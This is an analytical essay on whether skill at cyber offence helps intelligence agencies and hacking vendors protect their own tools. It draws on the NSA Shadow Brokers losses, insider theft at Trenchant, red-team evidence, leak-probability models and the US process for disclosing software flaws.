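# Whether offensive cyber excellence implies the ability to protect one's own secrets

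## What the question asks

Some of the world's most capable hackers have had their own hacking tools stolen. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish software stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA had a reputation as the world leader in breaking into foreign networks, but it "failed to protect its own", according to the Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) judged that an employee had taken hacking tools from the agency in spring 2016. Whether these losses are surprising depends on whether skill at attack implies the ability to protect one's own secrets.

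An offensive unit is a team whose job is to break into computer systems that belong to others. Self-protection means keeping one's own tools, files, people and plans from theft or exposure, which is a different job from defending a country or a customer. The organisations that face the problem differ a good deal:

- The NSA collects foreign communications for the United States. Its hackers worked in a group named Tailored Access Operations (TAO), which the Russian security company Kaspersky labelled the Equation Group.
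- The CIA, the US foreign intelligence service, builds its hacking tools in its Center for Cyber Intelligence.
- GCHQ is Britain's counterpart to the NSA.
- Intrusion vendors sell hacking tools, spyware or hacking services, usually to governments. One of them, Trenchant, advertises an "elite team" on its website, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025); the boss in the headline was Trenchant's own.
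- Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Kaspersky sell protection and publish reports on the hackers they catch.
- AI developers train models that anyone can run who copies the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and some of those models are now skilled hackers themselves.

### Three abilities

Breaking into systems, defending other people's systems and protecting one's own are three separate abilities, though people often talk as if they were one. A locksmith may be good at picking locks and at advising shopkeepers on security, and still leave a van full of picks unlocked overnight.

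Patience helps an attacker break into a network, because the attacker chooses the target and the moment and needs only one way in. Rob Joyce, then head of TAO, told a conference that in any large network "persistence and focus will get you in". Smeets (2022) quotes this remark in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* to argue against the idea that states depend mainly on secret software flaws.

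Defenders have more to get right than attackers do. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University describes a race to find flaws scattered at random through a system, which the attacker hopes to use and the defender hopes to fix. The defender's odds get worse as the system gets bigger. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has 100 flaws and the defender has a 95 per cent chance of fixing each one in time, independently of the rest. The attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, so the defender must fix them all. The chance of doing so is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent, and on average five flaws would remain.

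Slayton holds that defenders can improve their odds through good routine, such as continual scanning for flaws and prompt updates. They have complete access to their own systems, while attackers have only a few ways to approach them. Slayton judges that failures of defence "have largely been failures of management". Slayton also holds that attack and defence require very similar skills, and that attacking one's own systems is among the best ways to protect them. The people who do this are called a red team, which a glossary from NIST, the US standards agency, describes as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation in order to improve its security.

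If attack and defence take similar skills and failures come from management, a team can have all the skill it needs and still fail. The gap between skill and results should be widest when a team protects itself, because its members have to live with the restrictions. A consultant can tell a bank to take administrator passwords away from its traders without having to work there afterwards. Hackers who secure their own systems have to give up the convenient shared password and wait for permission to open a colleague's files, and the people they must guard against include one another. Slayton's claim about similar skills concerns attack and defence in general and doesn't address whether people with those skills will put up with the rules.

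### What an offensive unit has to lose

The best-known asset is the exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain access or control, much as jiggling a bent key in a particular way might open one brand of padlock. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, or an exploit for such a flaw. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* explains that the name refers to the number of days the maker has known about the flaw, but it applies the term to any flaw that does not yet have a public fix. NIST's *zero day attack* entry covers only previously unknown flaws.

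An exploit can last a long time if nobody notices it. Smeets's *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a RAND estimate that exploits last seven years on average, though about a quarter do not survive eighteen months and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. Hall and Rowe's *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* lists what the victim must do to stop an exploit from working: detect the attack, find the flaw behind it, analyze the attacker's code to learn its signatures, and then write and install a fix. Publishing the exploit spares defenders most of this work, because they have the code without having to detect an attack.

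An exploit may keep working for years against the many people who are slow to install fixes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three users during 2025: first a customer of a surveillance vendor, then a suspected Russian espionage group, then criminals operating from China who used it to steal cryptocurrency. Apple had fixed one of the central flaws in January 2024. Google could not establish how the kit passed from one user to the next. Hackers from North Korea to Russia also reused the stolen NSA tools, and hospitals in Britain, Indonesia and Pennsylvania had to turn patients away. So the owner of a lost exploit is harmed when it stops working on careful targets, and again when somebody uses it against the owner's allies.

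Source code, the human-readable text of a program, is worth more than the finished tool. A thief can use it to repair an exploit that an update has broken, or to adapt the tool to a new flaw. It also gives clues about who wrote it. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* reports that Rocky Cole of the phone-security company iVerify concluded from Coruna's code that English speakers had written it and that it was very likely a US government tool. Once investigators can recognise a unit's habits, they can look for them in older, unexplained break-ins.

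Target lists are also secrets. According to Smeets, GCHQ maintains a database of the computers that engineers and system administrators use in network operation centres around the world, because those people control access to other people's data. Anyone who finds their own computer in such a database can quickly replace it. A target list also reveals what a government wants to know. According to emptywheel's *The Doxing of Equation Group Hackers Raises Questions about the Legal Role* (2017), the Shadow Brokers' files revealed NSA interest in a Kuwaiti development fund and a Palestinian bank, which the agency's hackers had reached through a company that connects banks to the SWIFT payments network.

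The same files named some of the hackers. An operator's past can't be replaced the way engineers can rebuild a tool. Jake Williams, a former TAO operator whom the Shadow Brokers exposed on Twitter, cancelled a business trip to Singapore because he feared that a country he had once hacked might have him arrested. The fear was reasonable, because the United States had itself charged Chinese, Iranian and Russian government hackers by name.

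The last asset to protect is access already gained. Much of the NSA's spying used implants, hidden programs that sit on a target's machine for months or years and send files home. In February 2015 Kaspersky published a report on the Equation Group and updated its antivirus software to remove the implants it had found, and the NSA temporarily lost a considerable flow of intelligence. Officials said code names from the documents Edward Snowden took in 2013 had helped guide Kaspersky's search. Because these assets are connected, a unit that guards its exploits well but its slide presentations badly may still lose the exploits.

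An offensive unit must use its secrets on hostile computers to get any value from them, and someone may find them there. *A Matter of Time* argues that such tools differ from other weapons in the temporary nature of their power to do harm. Units ration them for this reason. The NSA's FOXACID system, for example, matched exploits to targets, keeping the most valuable for the most important targets and using less valuable ones against technically sophisticated victims who might notice. Some loss is therefore a normal part of the work. The question here is why units also lose secrets from their own premises and systems.

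### How the secrets get out

Secrets leave by outside intrusion, through an insider on the staff, through a contractor, or because someone operates carelessly.

An outsider who breaks into an offensive unit's network is doing what the unit does to others. Some TAO hackers thought a skilled and persistent attacker might have got through the NSA's defences. One explained, "I know we've done it to other countries."

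An insider is an employee or contractor with legitimate access who takes, leaks or mishandles secrets. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses the word more broadly, for anyone who has or had authorised access, and separates deliberate harm from negligence and accident. Peter Williams, who became Trenchant's general manager, acted deliberately. He admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Trenchant kept its sensitive code on a network with no connection to the internet, which is a strong barrier against foreign hackers but does little to stop a trusted colleague. Williams copied the code to a portable hard drive, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's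 Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

Contractors are insiders by this definition, but they deserve separate attention because another company employs them and may share responsibility for supervising them. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, filled his home, shed and car with agency documents and storage devices over many years. A cyber force may also have more insiders than the word "hackers" suggests. Smeets lists linguists, lawyers, analysts, testers and administrators among the staff an effective force needs, and many of them must know something worth stealing.

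Careless operation can expose secrets even when no insider steals them. One of Coruna's later users deployed a version meant for testing, which exposed the exploits and their internal code names. That is how Google learned the kit's name.

Real cases mix these routes. A TAO developer carelessly took hacking tools home, and Russian hackers then broke into his home computer and stole them. Sometimes the owner cannot tell how its secrets got out. Fifteen months into the Shadow Brokers investigation, officials still did not know whether they were dealing with a hack, a leak or both.

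How much one person can carry off depends on arrangements inside the organisation, which three terms help describe. A privileged user has more power over a system than ordinary users have. NIST's *privileged user* entry describes such a person as authorised "(and therefore, trusted)", and the difficulty lies in treating authorisation as grounds for trust. Compartmentation divides secrets so that each person can reach only what the job requires. NIST defines it as a way to control access more finely than classification levels alone allow. A mission system is a computer system that the operational unit runs for itself, outside the organisation's central IT. An office equivalent is a sales team's customer database on a machine that the IT department has never seen and does not back up.

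### Three meanings of "implies"

In its strongest sense, "implies" means that excellence at attack guarantees self-protection. A single counterexample refutes that claim, and the NSA is one. Its TAO unit ran the operation that made uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant destroy themselves, which shows the agency excelled at attack, yet it still lost its own hacking tools. The claim holds only if excellence is defined to include self-protection. Under that definition the NSA was never excellent, and the claim is useless because it is true by definition.

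A weaker and more interesting claim is that offensive excellence makes self-protection more likely. If so, among units whose secrets are equally tempting, P(loss | excellent attackers) should be lower than P(loss | ordinary attackers). Testing this requires a comparison group, so a list of famous failures can't settle it. Smeets counts more than 40 states with some kind of military cyber command, and outsiders know of serious losses at only a few.

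The condition about temptation matters too. An excellent unit that faces twenty serious attempts a year and stops 95 per cent of them suffers one loss a year on average, and so does a mediocre unit that faces two and stops half. Any given attempt is one-tenth as likely to succeed against the excellent unit, but a newspaper reader would call the two equally leaky.

The claim can also mean that offensive excellence gives a unit the means to protect its own secrets, though the unit may not use them. A single failure does not refute this version. The useful evidence comes from inside the organisation: whether the unit knew of the weakness, whether it had a way to close it, and who decided to leave it open. The risk is that someone determined to defend the claim can attribute any loss to unused means. It should count against the claim if a unit set its best attackers on its own systems, fixed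 everything they found, and then lost its secrets by a path they had tested.

On the carry-over view, skill at attack makes an organisation more likely to protect itself well. On the crowding-out view, an offensive mission makes this less likely because it draws effort and status away from self-protection. On the authority view, attack skill helps only where someone independent of the mission can impose security on it. This third view concerns the means of protection and who can insist that a unit use them.

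## The case that skilled attackers make the best defenders

People who have broken into hundreds of networks have seen how networks fail, and they have probably learned something they can use to protect their own. Many people in security hold some version of this carry-over view. In *Why You Should Start with the Offense*, Kranch, writing from the US Military Academy, argues that hacking techniques are the best way to teach cybersecurity, even to students training as defenders.

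Dave Aitel made a bolder claim in 2015 on Dailydave, a security mailing list, that the best defence is an "obviously unbeatable offense". He credited American cyber attacks with bringing about President Obama's agreements with Iran and China. Shostack (2015), in *Re: In Defense of Offense*, replied that it was hard to picture a decisive attack in cyberspace. The NSA could recover even from a break-in at the server where it stored its spying software. In any case, Aitel was talking about deterrence rather than skill. A reputation for powerful attacks might make a foreign government hesitate, but it wouldn't stop an employee from copying secrets onto a portable hard drive.

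### Slayton's argument

Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) argues that attack and defence draw on the same abilities. It compares the value of an operation to the attacker with the value of defence to the defender, each minus its cost. Those costs depend mainly on how well each organisation creates and manages complex information technology, so an organisation that does this well should be able to attack and defend cheaply. Individuals' skills also carry over, because defending a system requires understanding how someone might compromise it.

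In the Belfer Center brief, Slayton concludes that armed forces needn't hack their adversaries to stay ready for attack, because defensive work maintains the same abilities. This supports the carry-over view less than one might expect, since Slayton wants states to rely on skills transferring from defence to attack, while that view depends on transfer from attack to defence.

Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, describes defence as usually, though not always, more complex than offence, so people who have mastered offence haven't yet shown that they can defend. Slayton also blames most failures of defence on management, which means that an offensive unit's successes partly reflect how badly other people run their networks.

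Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked the centrifuges at Natanz, is an exception because the attackers had the harder job. Slayton estimates that they spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the Iranian defenders only tens of millions. An organisation that can complete such a project can plainly manage complexity. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, and that Slayton doesn't follow up what he considers the article's most important point, about skill and talent. Slayton answers that influential cases deserve study even when they are untypical, and that more than a quarter of the article deals with skill. That is a fair answer, but it leaves only one case to support the view that skill in attack carries over to defence.

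Slayton's response to Valeriano ends with questions for future research, including whether offensive and defensive skills can be told apart at all. Maschmeyer (2026) thinks they can. In *Deception and Detection*, he argues that AI will help defenders more than attackers because attack depends on creative deception and defence on recognising patterns. If he is right, skill at deception would be of limited use to someone reading network logs.

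### A classroom test

The closest thing to a measurement comes from *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, a study by Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos of 75 students on an introductory security course at New York University. Each student wrote a small program that controlled who could read, overwrite or add to a file, then received everyone else's programs and wrote attacks to get past them. The researchers ran 325 working attacks against 61 working defences, for a total of 19,825 trials. They scored each student on attack by the share of defences the student broke, and on defence by the share of attackers who failed to break the student's own program.

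Students who defended well also attacked well, but only some of those who attacked well had written good defences. Apparently it is easier to find a flaw in someone else's program than to notice a bad assumption in your own. One would expect this pattern if defence is harder than attack and requires most of what an attacker needs to know.

The study was a homework exercise that gave students a week to build defences and a week to attack, and the researchers say their results don't prove causation. Because students handed in their defences before they attacked anything, the study also can't show whether it helps to attack your own program and then repair it, which is what someone who believes attacking skill carries over to defence would recommend.

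In *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education*, Mink and Greifeneder (2010) compared a course built around attack techniques with one built around protection. The results tended to favour the attack course, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

### What attackers know about networks

Even if skill transfers poorly, attackers pick up knowledge that defenders lack. Rob Joyce's 2016 conference talk, the one in which he credited persistence and focus, was mostly advice on how to keep his own hackers at TAO out. According to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016), he described an intrusion in six stages:

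1. studying the target
2. breaking in
3. securing a lasting foothold
4. installing tools
5. moving sideways through the network
6. collecting the data and getting it out

Joyce said that TAO often knew a network better than the people who ran it, because TAO knew what was actually running rather than just what was meant to be installed. Packet Storm's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System* gives his examples of weaknesses that attackers can use, including a password written into a piece of software, an old protocol that sends passwords unencrypted, the building's heating system, and a device from home on which an employee's children have installed games. If a test finds 97 things sound and three obscure ones faulty, a state's hackers will go for the three. Even a gap that lasts a weekend, while a supplier repairs a machine remotely, may be enough.

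Someone who knows how intrusions work can rank repairs by whether they would have stopped a real one, and Joyce's advice fits his six stages of an intrusion fairly well. Prompt updates close the known flaws that many break-ins use. Whitelisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs, makes it harder to gain a foothold. Tight limits on privileges make a stolen password less useful, and dividing a network into segments limits where an intruder can go. According to Good Morning America, Joyce told the audience that nothing frustrated his hackers more than being inside a network and knowing where their target was but having no path to it. He said they were also frustrated by a device that records network traffic, provided that an administrator reads the logs.

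Little of this was new to specialists. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, found "nothing really surprising" in the talk. A defender could have collected the same advice without attacking anyone. The attacker contributes by picking out, from a very long list of standard recommendations, the few that hinder attackers. It is hard to say how much of that Joyce learned by attacking, because before he took over TAO he was deputy director of the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive arm, according to his conference biography in *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016).

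### Spying on the other side's hackers

An offensive unit can also break into the computers of those attacking its own side. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan uses documents from Edward Snowden's leaks to describe how the NSA did this. The agency calls the practice "foreign intelligence in support of dynamic defense".

In one case, the NSA's defenders asked TAO to help them learn more about a group of Chinese hackers the agency called BYZANTINE CANDOR. TAO broke into machines the group used as staging posts and watched it work from there. It then broke into five of the computers from which the hackers launched their operations and took the source code of their tools and information about future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials.

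Defenders can use such material before an attack arrives. If they know which servers the attackers will use, they can block traffic from them. If they have a copy of the malicious code, they can program their systems to recognise it and search their own networks for earlier break-ins they missed. The NSA fed what it learned into an automated system that could block an attack, slow it down, or let the attackers believe it had worked. By 2011 the agency was using the system against 28 major categories of threat. According to its files, its defenders also foresaw and stopped an attempted Chinese cyberattack on four military leaders, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

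This is the best argument that offensive skill carries over to defense, because a team that only defends can't do it. But the success stories come from the NSA's own files, and hacking skill doesn't fully explain them. Buchanan points out that the United States can collect a great deal of traffic from the core of the internet with telecommunications companies' help, so it probably depends less on break-ins for this purpose than other countries do.

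Another limitation of the method is that it targets outsiders. The public can read about BYZANTINE CANDOR because Snowden, a contractor with legitimate access, leaked the documents. TAO could have read every file on those five Chinese computers without learning that he would do so.

Intelligence also has to reach someone who can act on it. In CSIS's *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA's Rob Joyce*, Joyce, by then the NSA's cybersecurity director, says the agency used to pass warnings to companies through intermediaries but now pairs one of its analysts with one from the company. He says companies see so many threats that they often don't know which to worry about, and the most useful thing the NSA can give them is context. He adds that a secret warning is little use to a company if the people who must act on it aren't allowed to see it. An offensive unit that defends itself should have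 less trouble with this, since its staff already hold clearances.

### Attacking one's own systems

Red teams are the most direct use of attack skill in defence, and they give defenders practice at noticing intruders. Good evidence that red teams work would be that organisations with them later suffer fewer breaches, or discover breaches sooner, than similar organisations without them.

Nobody seems to have produced field evidence that red-team exercises or penetration tests (attempts to break in with the owner's permission) improve security. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 field studies of security measures at real organisations, and none of the results it reports concerns either practice. The nearest is an IBM study in which breaches cost less at firms that had an incident-response plan and tested it, but such tests rehearse what to do after somebody has got in.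 The gap shouldn't count heavily against red teams, because researchers have mostly studied what they can measure easily, often by scanning networks from outside, and such scans can't detect whether a firm runs exercises.

Organisations that use red teams tend to measure how quickly defenders respond to an intruder. CISA (2024) describes an unannounced assessment in which its red team imitated a foreign state's hackers on a federal civilian agency's network. One aim of such assessments is to measure how long an intruder could stay there. Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact* recommends timing how long defenders take to detect, contain and evict the red team, rather than counting the flaws it finds. These measures are sensible, and time to detection is close to what matters when someone steals a hacking tool. But defenders may get faster partly because they have learned the red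 team's habits.

In 2015, Slayton looked for better numbers and asked an organiser of the NSA's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a breach took. The organiser replied that nobody counted, because recording each attempt would distract the attackers. The exercises were also too artificial to provide good data, since their purpose was to teach.

*When red teams go off the rails, who's at fault?*, by the security company Expel, argues that clients judge a red team by how far it gets, which pushes the team to get in by any means. Expel found that red-team exercises accounted for 32.2 per cent of the incidents it saw in cloud infrastructure, more than any other cause, but cloud infrastructure produced only 2.5 per cent of all the incidents it saw. A client that fixes whatever the red team used may therefore be closing a route that real attackers seldom take.

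Testing also doesn't fix weaknesses by itself. Joyce recalled cases in which NSA testers gave an organisation a list of its weaknesses, returned two years later and found the same ones unfixed. The testers now begin return visits by checking the old list. The case for red teams currently rests on good reasoning and practitioners' experience rather than on any measured effect on breaches.

### One way in, and every way in

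The standard objection to the carry-over view is that finding one way in is a different task from closing all of them. Schneier (2017), in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, gives this as one of his main reasons for thinking attack is easier than defence. Joyce, who had spent decades at the NSA, illustrated the point at CSIS when he said that someone who did a little research on him and tried a few times could write an email that would get him to click on a malicious link. He recommended designing systems on the assumption that somebody will click.

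That remedy is also the best reply to the objection. Breaking in is only the second of Joyce's six stages, and the defender can still stop the intruder at any of the four that follow. If, for illustration, the defender had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching the intruder at each of those four stages, the intruder would get through all of them about 24 per cent of the time (0.7^4). People who have carried out those stages should know where they tend to go wrong.

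The calculation changes when the thief is an insider. An employee with legitimate access already has a foothold and a path to the data, so only the final stage remains, and the chance of success rises from 24 to 70 per cent. Some of Joyce's advice would still help. Limits on access apply to employees too, and he recommended treating it as a warning sign when a user opens data on the network for the first time.

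Another gap in the evidence is that most of it concerns defending somebody else. Joyce was advising companies, and TAO's raid on the Chinese hackers helped protect officials and contractors across the government. We can learn little from either about how well TAO protected its own tools, which the Shadow Brokers began to publish later in the year of Joyce's talk.

### Where to spend first

Defenders who value attackers' advice can argue that it shows them which flaws to fix first. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites research that found attackers only ever use about 5 per cent of software flaws. Imagine an organisation with 1,000 flaws, of which attackers will use 50, and enough staff to repair 100. If the staff choose at random, about 45 of those 50 will remain. If an experienced attacker chooses for them and catches 40, ten will remain.

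How much this helps depends on the attacker. A criminal who tries one of the 50 at random and then moves on gets in 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 20 per cent in the second, but a patient state that tries all 50 gets in in both cases.

For ordinary firms, the insurance data suggest that the attackers' priorities are about right. The review found that hardening (closing or locking down whatever an intruder might use) and prompt updates were the measures most consistently linked to fewer incidents. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, firms that used hardening techniques were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim, the largest effect in the study. Controlling privileged accounts came second, at 2.92. These are correlations, and firms that harden their systems probably do other things well too.

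However, a firm no longer needs its own hackers to get this kind of guidance. CISA publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and anyone can work through it.

An offensive unit has to plan for a patient state attacker, because its exploits and target lists are what a rival intelligence service most wants. Choosing better which flaws to repair will help it less than it would help a bank. It has more to gain from the measures Joyce recommended for the later stages of an intrusion, such as giving fewer people access and having someone read the logs, and its hackers know better than most people why those measures work.

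## The case that an offensive mission crowds out internal security

People can know why a security measure works and still have good reasons not to adopt it. On the crowding-out view, sensible people in an offensive unit will guard their own secrets poorly because of what the unit rewards, how fast its tools lose value, how freely its teams share code, and who is harmed when a tool leaks.

### What managers can see

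A hacker who spends a month breaking into a foreign ministry comes back with its files. A colleague who spends the same month tightening access to the unit's own tools has nothing comparable to show, and if the work prevented a theft, nobody will know. The security researcher who writes as the grugq says that attackers get proof of their successes, while defenders get only occasional proof of their failures.

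Managers who award promotions and budgets on evidence will therefore favour offensive operations, even if they have nothing against security. Suppose good internal security cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 10 per cent to 5. Over ten years, about 35 per cent of units with poor security would suffer no theft, and about 40 per cent of those with good security would suffer at least one. A manager who judged security staff by whether thefts occurred would often promote the wrong people.

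Recruitment and retention may add to the problem. In *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Smeets asks how a military cyber command that may not operate in peacetime can recruit, train and keep the right people. If hackers join to hack, a commander who takes them off operations to secure the unit's own network risks losing them.

The bias may also come from senior leaders. Smythe's *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* compares American cyber policy with the thinking of Europe's general staffs before 1914, who planned recklessly for attack when defence had the advantage. It cites a 2018 statement in which US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, spoke of "removing constraints on our speed and agility". This is weak evidence about self-protection, because the statement concerned operations against adversaries, and a country can overrate attack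 while its hackers still secure their own systems.

### Tools that lose their value

Offensive units also have a reason to hurry. Smeets's *A Matter of Time* compares a cyberweapon to an American option, a financial contract that its owner may use at any time before it expires. The weapon's value fluctuates, and occasionally it collapses because someone else has used the same weapon. The owner can't predict the collapse, so the longer a tool spends in a security review, the greater the chance that it becomes worthless before it can be used.

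Strategists disagree about when the owner of a cyberweapon will use it. According to *A Matter of Time*, Martin Libicki expects owners to save it for when they need it most, while Andrew Krepinevich expects them to use it before they lose it. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev think the answer depends on the type of weapon and on whether the stakes stay constant. In the article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Smeets argues that buyers who don't know who else owns an exploit have an added reason to use it quickly, before another owner exposes it. He compares the situation to overfishing.

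Because offensive tools lose value, developers must also constantly rebuild them. Smeets (2018), in *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*, argues that a state that wants to attack an opponent's armed forces at short notice needs separate tools for several possible kinds of conflict, and must continually maintain them all. A developer who maintains a dozen tools will resent a security rule that adds a day to each repair.

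But exploits probably lose value too slowly to explain the hurry. If they last seven years on average, as RAND estimated, and fail at a steady rate, a two-week security review carries only about a 0.5 per cent chance that the tool will stop working in the meantime, which is a small risk for a useful check. A unit that skips the review is probably responding to something more immediate, such as a target who will replace a laptop next week or a superior who wants results by Friday.

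RAND's estimate dates from 2017, and AI has since sped up the search for flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws made public in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports a measurable change of pace in both discovery and exploitation. Offensive units could have fewer exploits to use as a result, according to *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026). If the average life of an exploit fell to one year, the same two-week review would carry a nearly 4 per cent chance of losing the tool, and the argument for skipping the review would be harder to dismiss.

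Security work can also stop operations. Hendrix and Faler report that outages in November 2026 at several organisations, including the NSA, suggested that the rush to install fixes was breaking systems.

A tool's short life also limits how much its owner will spend to guard it. A unit that expects an exploit to be useless against careful targets within two years has little reason to protect it for five. But a thief who is content with careless targets may still want it after five years, as criminals still wanted the Coruna kit.

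### How many people can reach the tools

The security expert Matthew Monte, whom Smythe quotes, says that hacking tools and infrastructure are expensive to build, though breaking into one more network may be cheap once they exist. A unit that has paid for a good implant will therefore want all its teams to use it, and the easiest way to arrange that is a shared library that everyone can open.

A library of offensive tools takes up very little space. *A Matter of Time* quotes a former executive at an American defence contractor who told Reuters that the job was having "25 zero-days on a USB stick, ready to go". In SC Magazine's *Extreme hoarders*, the lawyer Edward McAndrew calls keeping all the tools in one place "a recipe for disaster".

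A simple calculation shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a loss, whether through malice, carelessness or a stolen password, and that each person's chance is independent of everyone else's. With n people over t years, the chance of at least one loss is:

P = 1 − 0.999^(n × t)

For 200 people over five years, this gives 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. For 20 people, it gives 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent.

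This formula depends only on how many people have access, for how long, and how likely each of them is to cause a loss. Attack skill is not a separate factor, but it could still change the 0.1 per cent. Experienced hackers may be harder to fool with a malicious email, but they are also better at getting round restrictions that annoy them, and practice at breaking into foreign networks doesn't make anyone more honest. To match the benefit of cutting access from 200 people to 20, skill would have to make each person about ten times less likely to cause a loss. The 200 may also include contractors whom another company supervises.

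The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because people in one unit share managers, passwords and grievances. Suppose instead that the unit is equally likely to be well run, with a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent per person, or badly run, with a risk of 0.19 per cent. The average risk is still 0.1 per cent. The chance that 200 people cause at least one loss in five years is then 9.5 per cent in a well-run unit and 85 per cent in a badly run one. These average about 47 per cent, compared with 63 per cent under independence. A unit that has just suffered a loss is probably badly run, and should therefore expect more losses.

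Monitoring reduces the risk per person. If the unit records what people do on its systems and this stops half of all losses, the chance of at least one loss among 200 people, again assuming independence, drops from 63 to 39 per cent. Monitoring would have to stop nine in ten losses to match the effect of cutting access to 20 people. Attack skill might help here, because someone who has stolen a lot of data should recognise the signs of theft in a log, if the unit gives that person time to read it.

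Compartmentation makes leaks smaller but no less likely. If the unit splits its library into ten parts and gives 20 people access to each, the chance that something leaks within five years is still 63 per cent. But any given tool now has only a 9.5 per cent chance of leaking, and a typical leak exposes a tenth of the library. The drawback is that teams must write some code twice or wait for permission to borrow it, which is hard to accept for people who already feel short of time.

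### Who pays for a leak

A unit that loses an exploit has to replace it, but outsiders suffer much of the other harm. The hospitals hit by attacks using the NSA's stolen tools had no say in how the agency stored those tools. Suppose a leak would cost a unit $10 million and outsiders $1 billion, and a security measure costing $1 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 5 per cent to 2. The measure would reduce the unit's own losses by an average of $300,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so a unit that counts only those losses would reject it. It would reduce the combined losses of the unit and outsiders by an average of $30.3 million a year.

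The harm spreads so widely because units stockpile zero-days, keeping them secret for later use rather than reporting them to the software's maker. Someone who steals a zero-day in a common operating system can break into any computer that has the flaw, including computers in the unit's own country, until the maker writes a fix and the owners install it. The unit can shorten this period by warning the maker, but only if it knows about the theft and is willing to give up the exploit. Slayton's brief for the Belfer Center adds that a secret stockpile leaves critical infrastructure open to attack. This is true even without a theft, since somebody else may find the same flaws.

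Moore, Friedman and Procaccia's *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* models the decision to stockpile software flaws as a game between two rival states. A state that finds a flaw can keep it for attack or have the maker fix it, which protects both countries. A state gains 1 if it has a flaw that its rival lacks, and the rival loses 1. While the flaw remains open, each country's public suffers harm δ, a number between 0 and 1, from crime and other threats. The first state's relative ability to find flaws is p, and the rival's is 1 − p.

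If the rival fixes the flaws it finds, the first state does better by stockpiling, so the two never settle on mutual defence unless δ reaches 1. If the rival stockpiles, the model's inequalities imply that the first state will too, as long as δ is no more than p/(2 − p). That limit is one-third for evenly matched states, where p is 0.5, and two-thirds for a state with p at 0.8. In this model, then, the better a state is at finding flaws, the more harm to its own public it will accept before it fixes any. If the people deciding ignore that harm, δ is zero and both sides always stockpile.

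The model concerns a state's protection of its public, so it offers little evidence about how well an offensive unit secures its own files. It also accounts for a rival discovering the same flaw but not for a rival stealing the stockpile, which would be a further drawback of having one. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks suggests that a state that depends heavily on computers should limit the damage by preferring, other things being equal, operations whose techniques are unlikely to spread to its adversaries.

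### Deciding which flaws to disclose

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is a US procedure meant to make agencies consider the harm to outsiders. The White House published its charter in November 2017, amid concern about the loss of government hacking tools (The Washington Times, 2017). The charter gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity and favours disclosing a flaw unless there is an overriding reason to use it (United States Government, 2017).

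Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the original 2010 version of the government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws. An agency that finds a flaw sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to say how disclosing or keeping the flaw would affect their work. If they can't agree, a board votes. If the vote is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so. The board reviews any flaw it votes to withhold again the following year.

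This procedure deals with theft only indirectly. The board reconsiders a withheld flaw early if the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting it, but by then the harm has begun. A thief who keeps the flaw secret for later use wouldn't trigger an early review. The board also considers flaws one at a time, although a thief may take the whole stockpile. It might judge each of 50 flaws safe enough to keep even when keeping all 50 is too risky.

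Some flaws are exempt from review, including those an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement. Sellers ask for these agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exemption covers flaws the government has good reason to think others will also have.

People outside the government can't tell how well the process works. The government disclosed 39 zero-days in 2023, including ten that the board had earlier chosen to withhold, but it doesn't publish how many it kept. Katie Moussouris, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to estimate the risk from many flaws, because it doesn't know how many other companies have built the faulty code into medical devices or banking machines.

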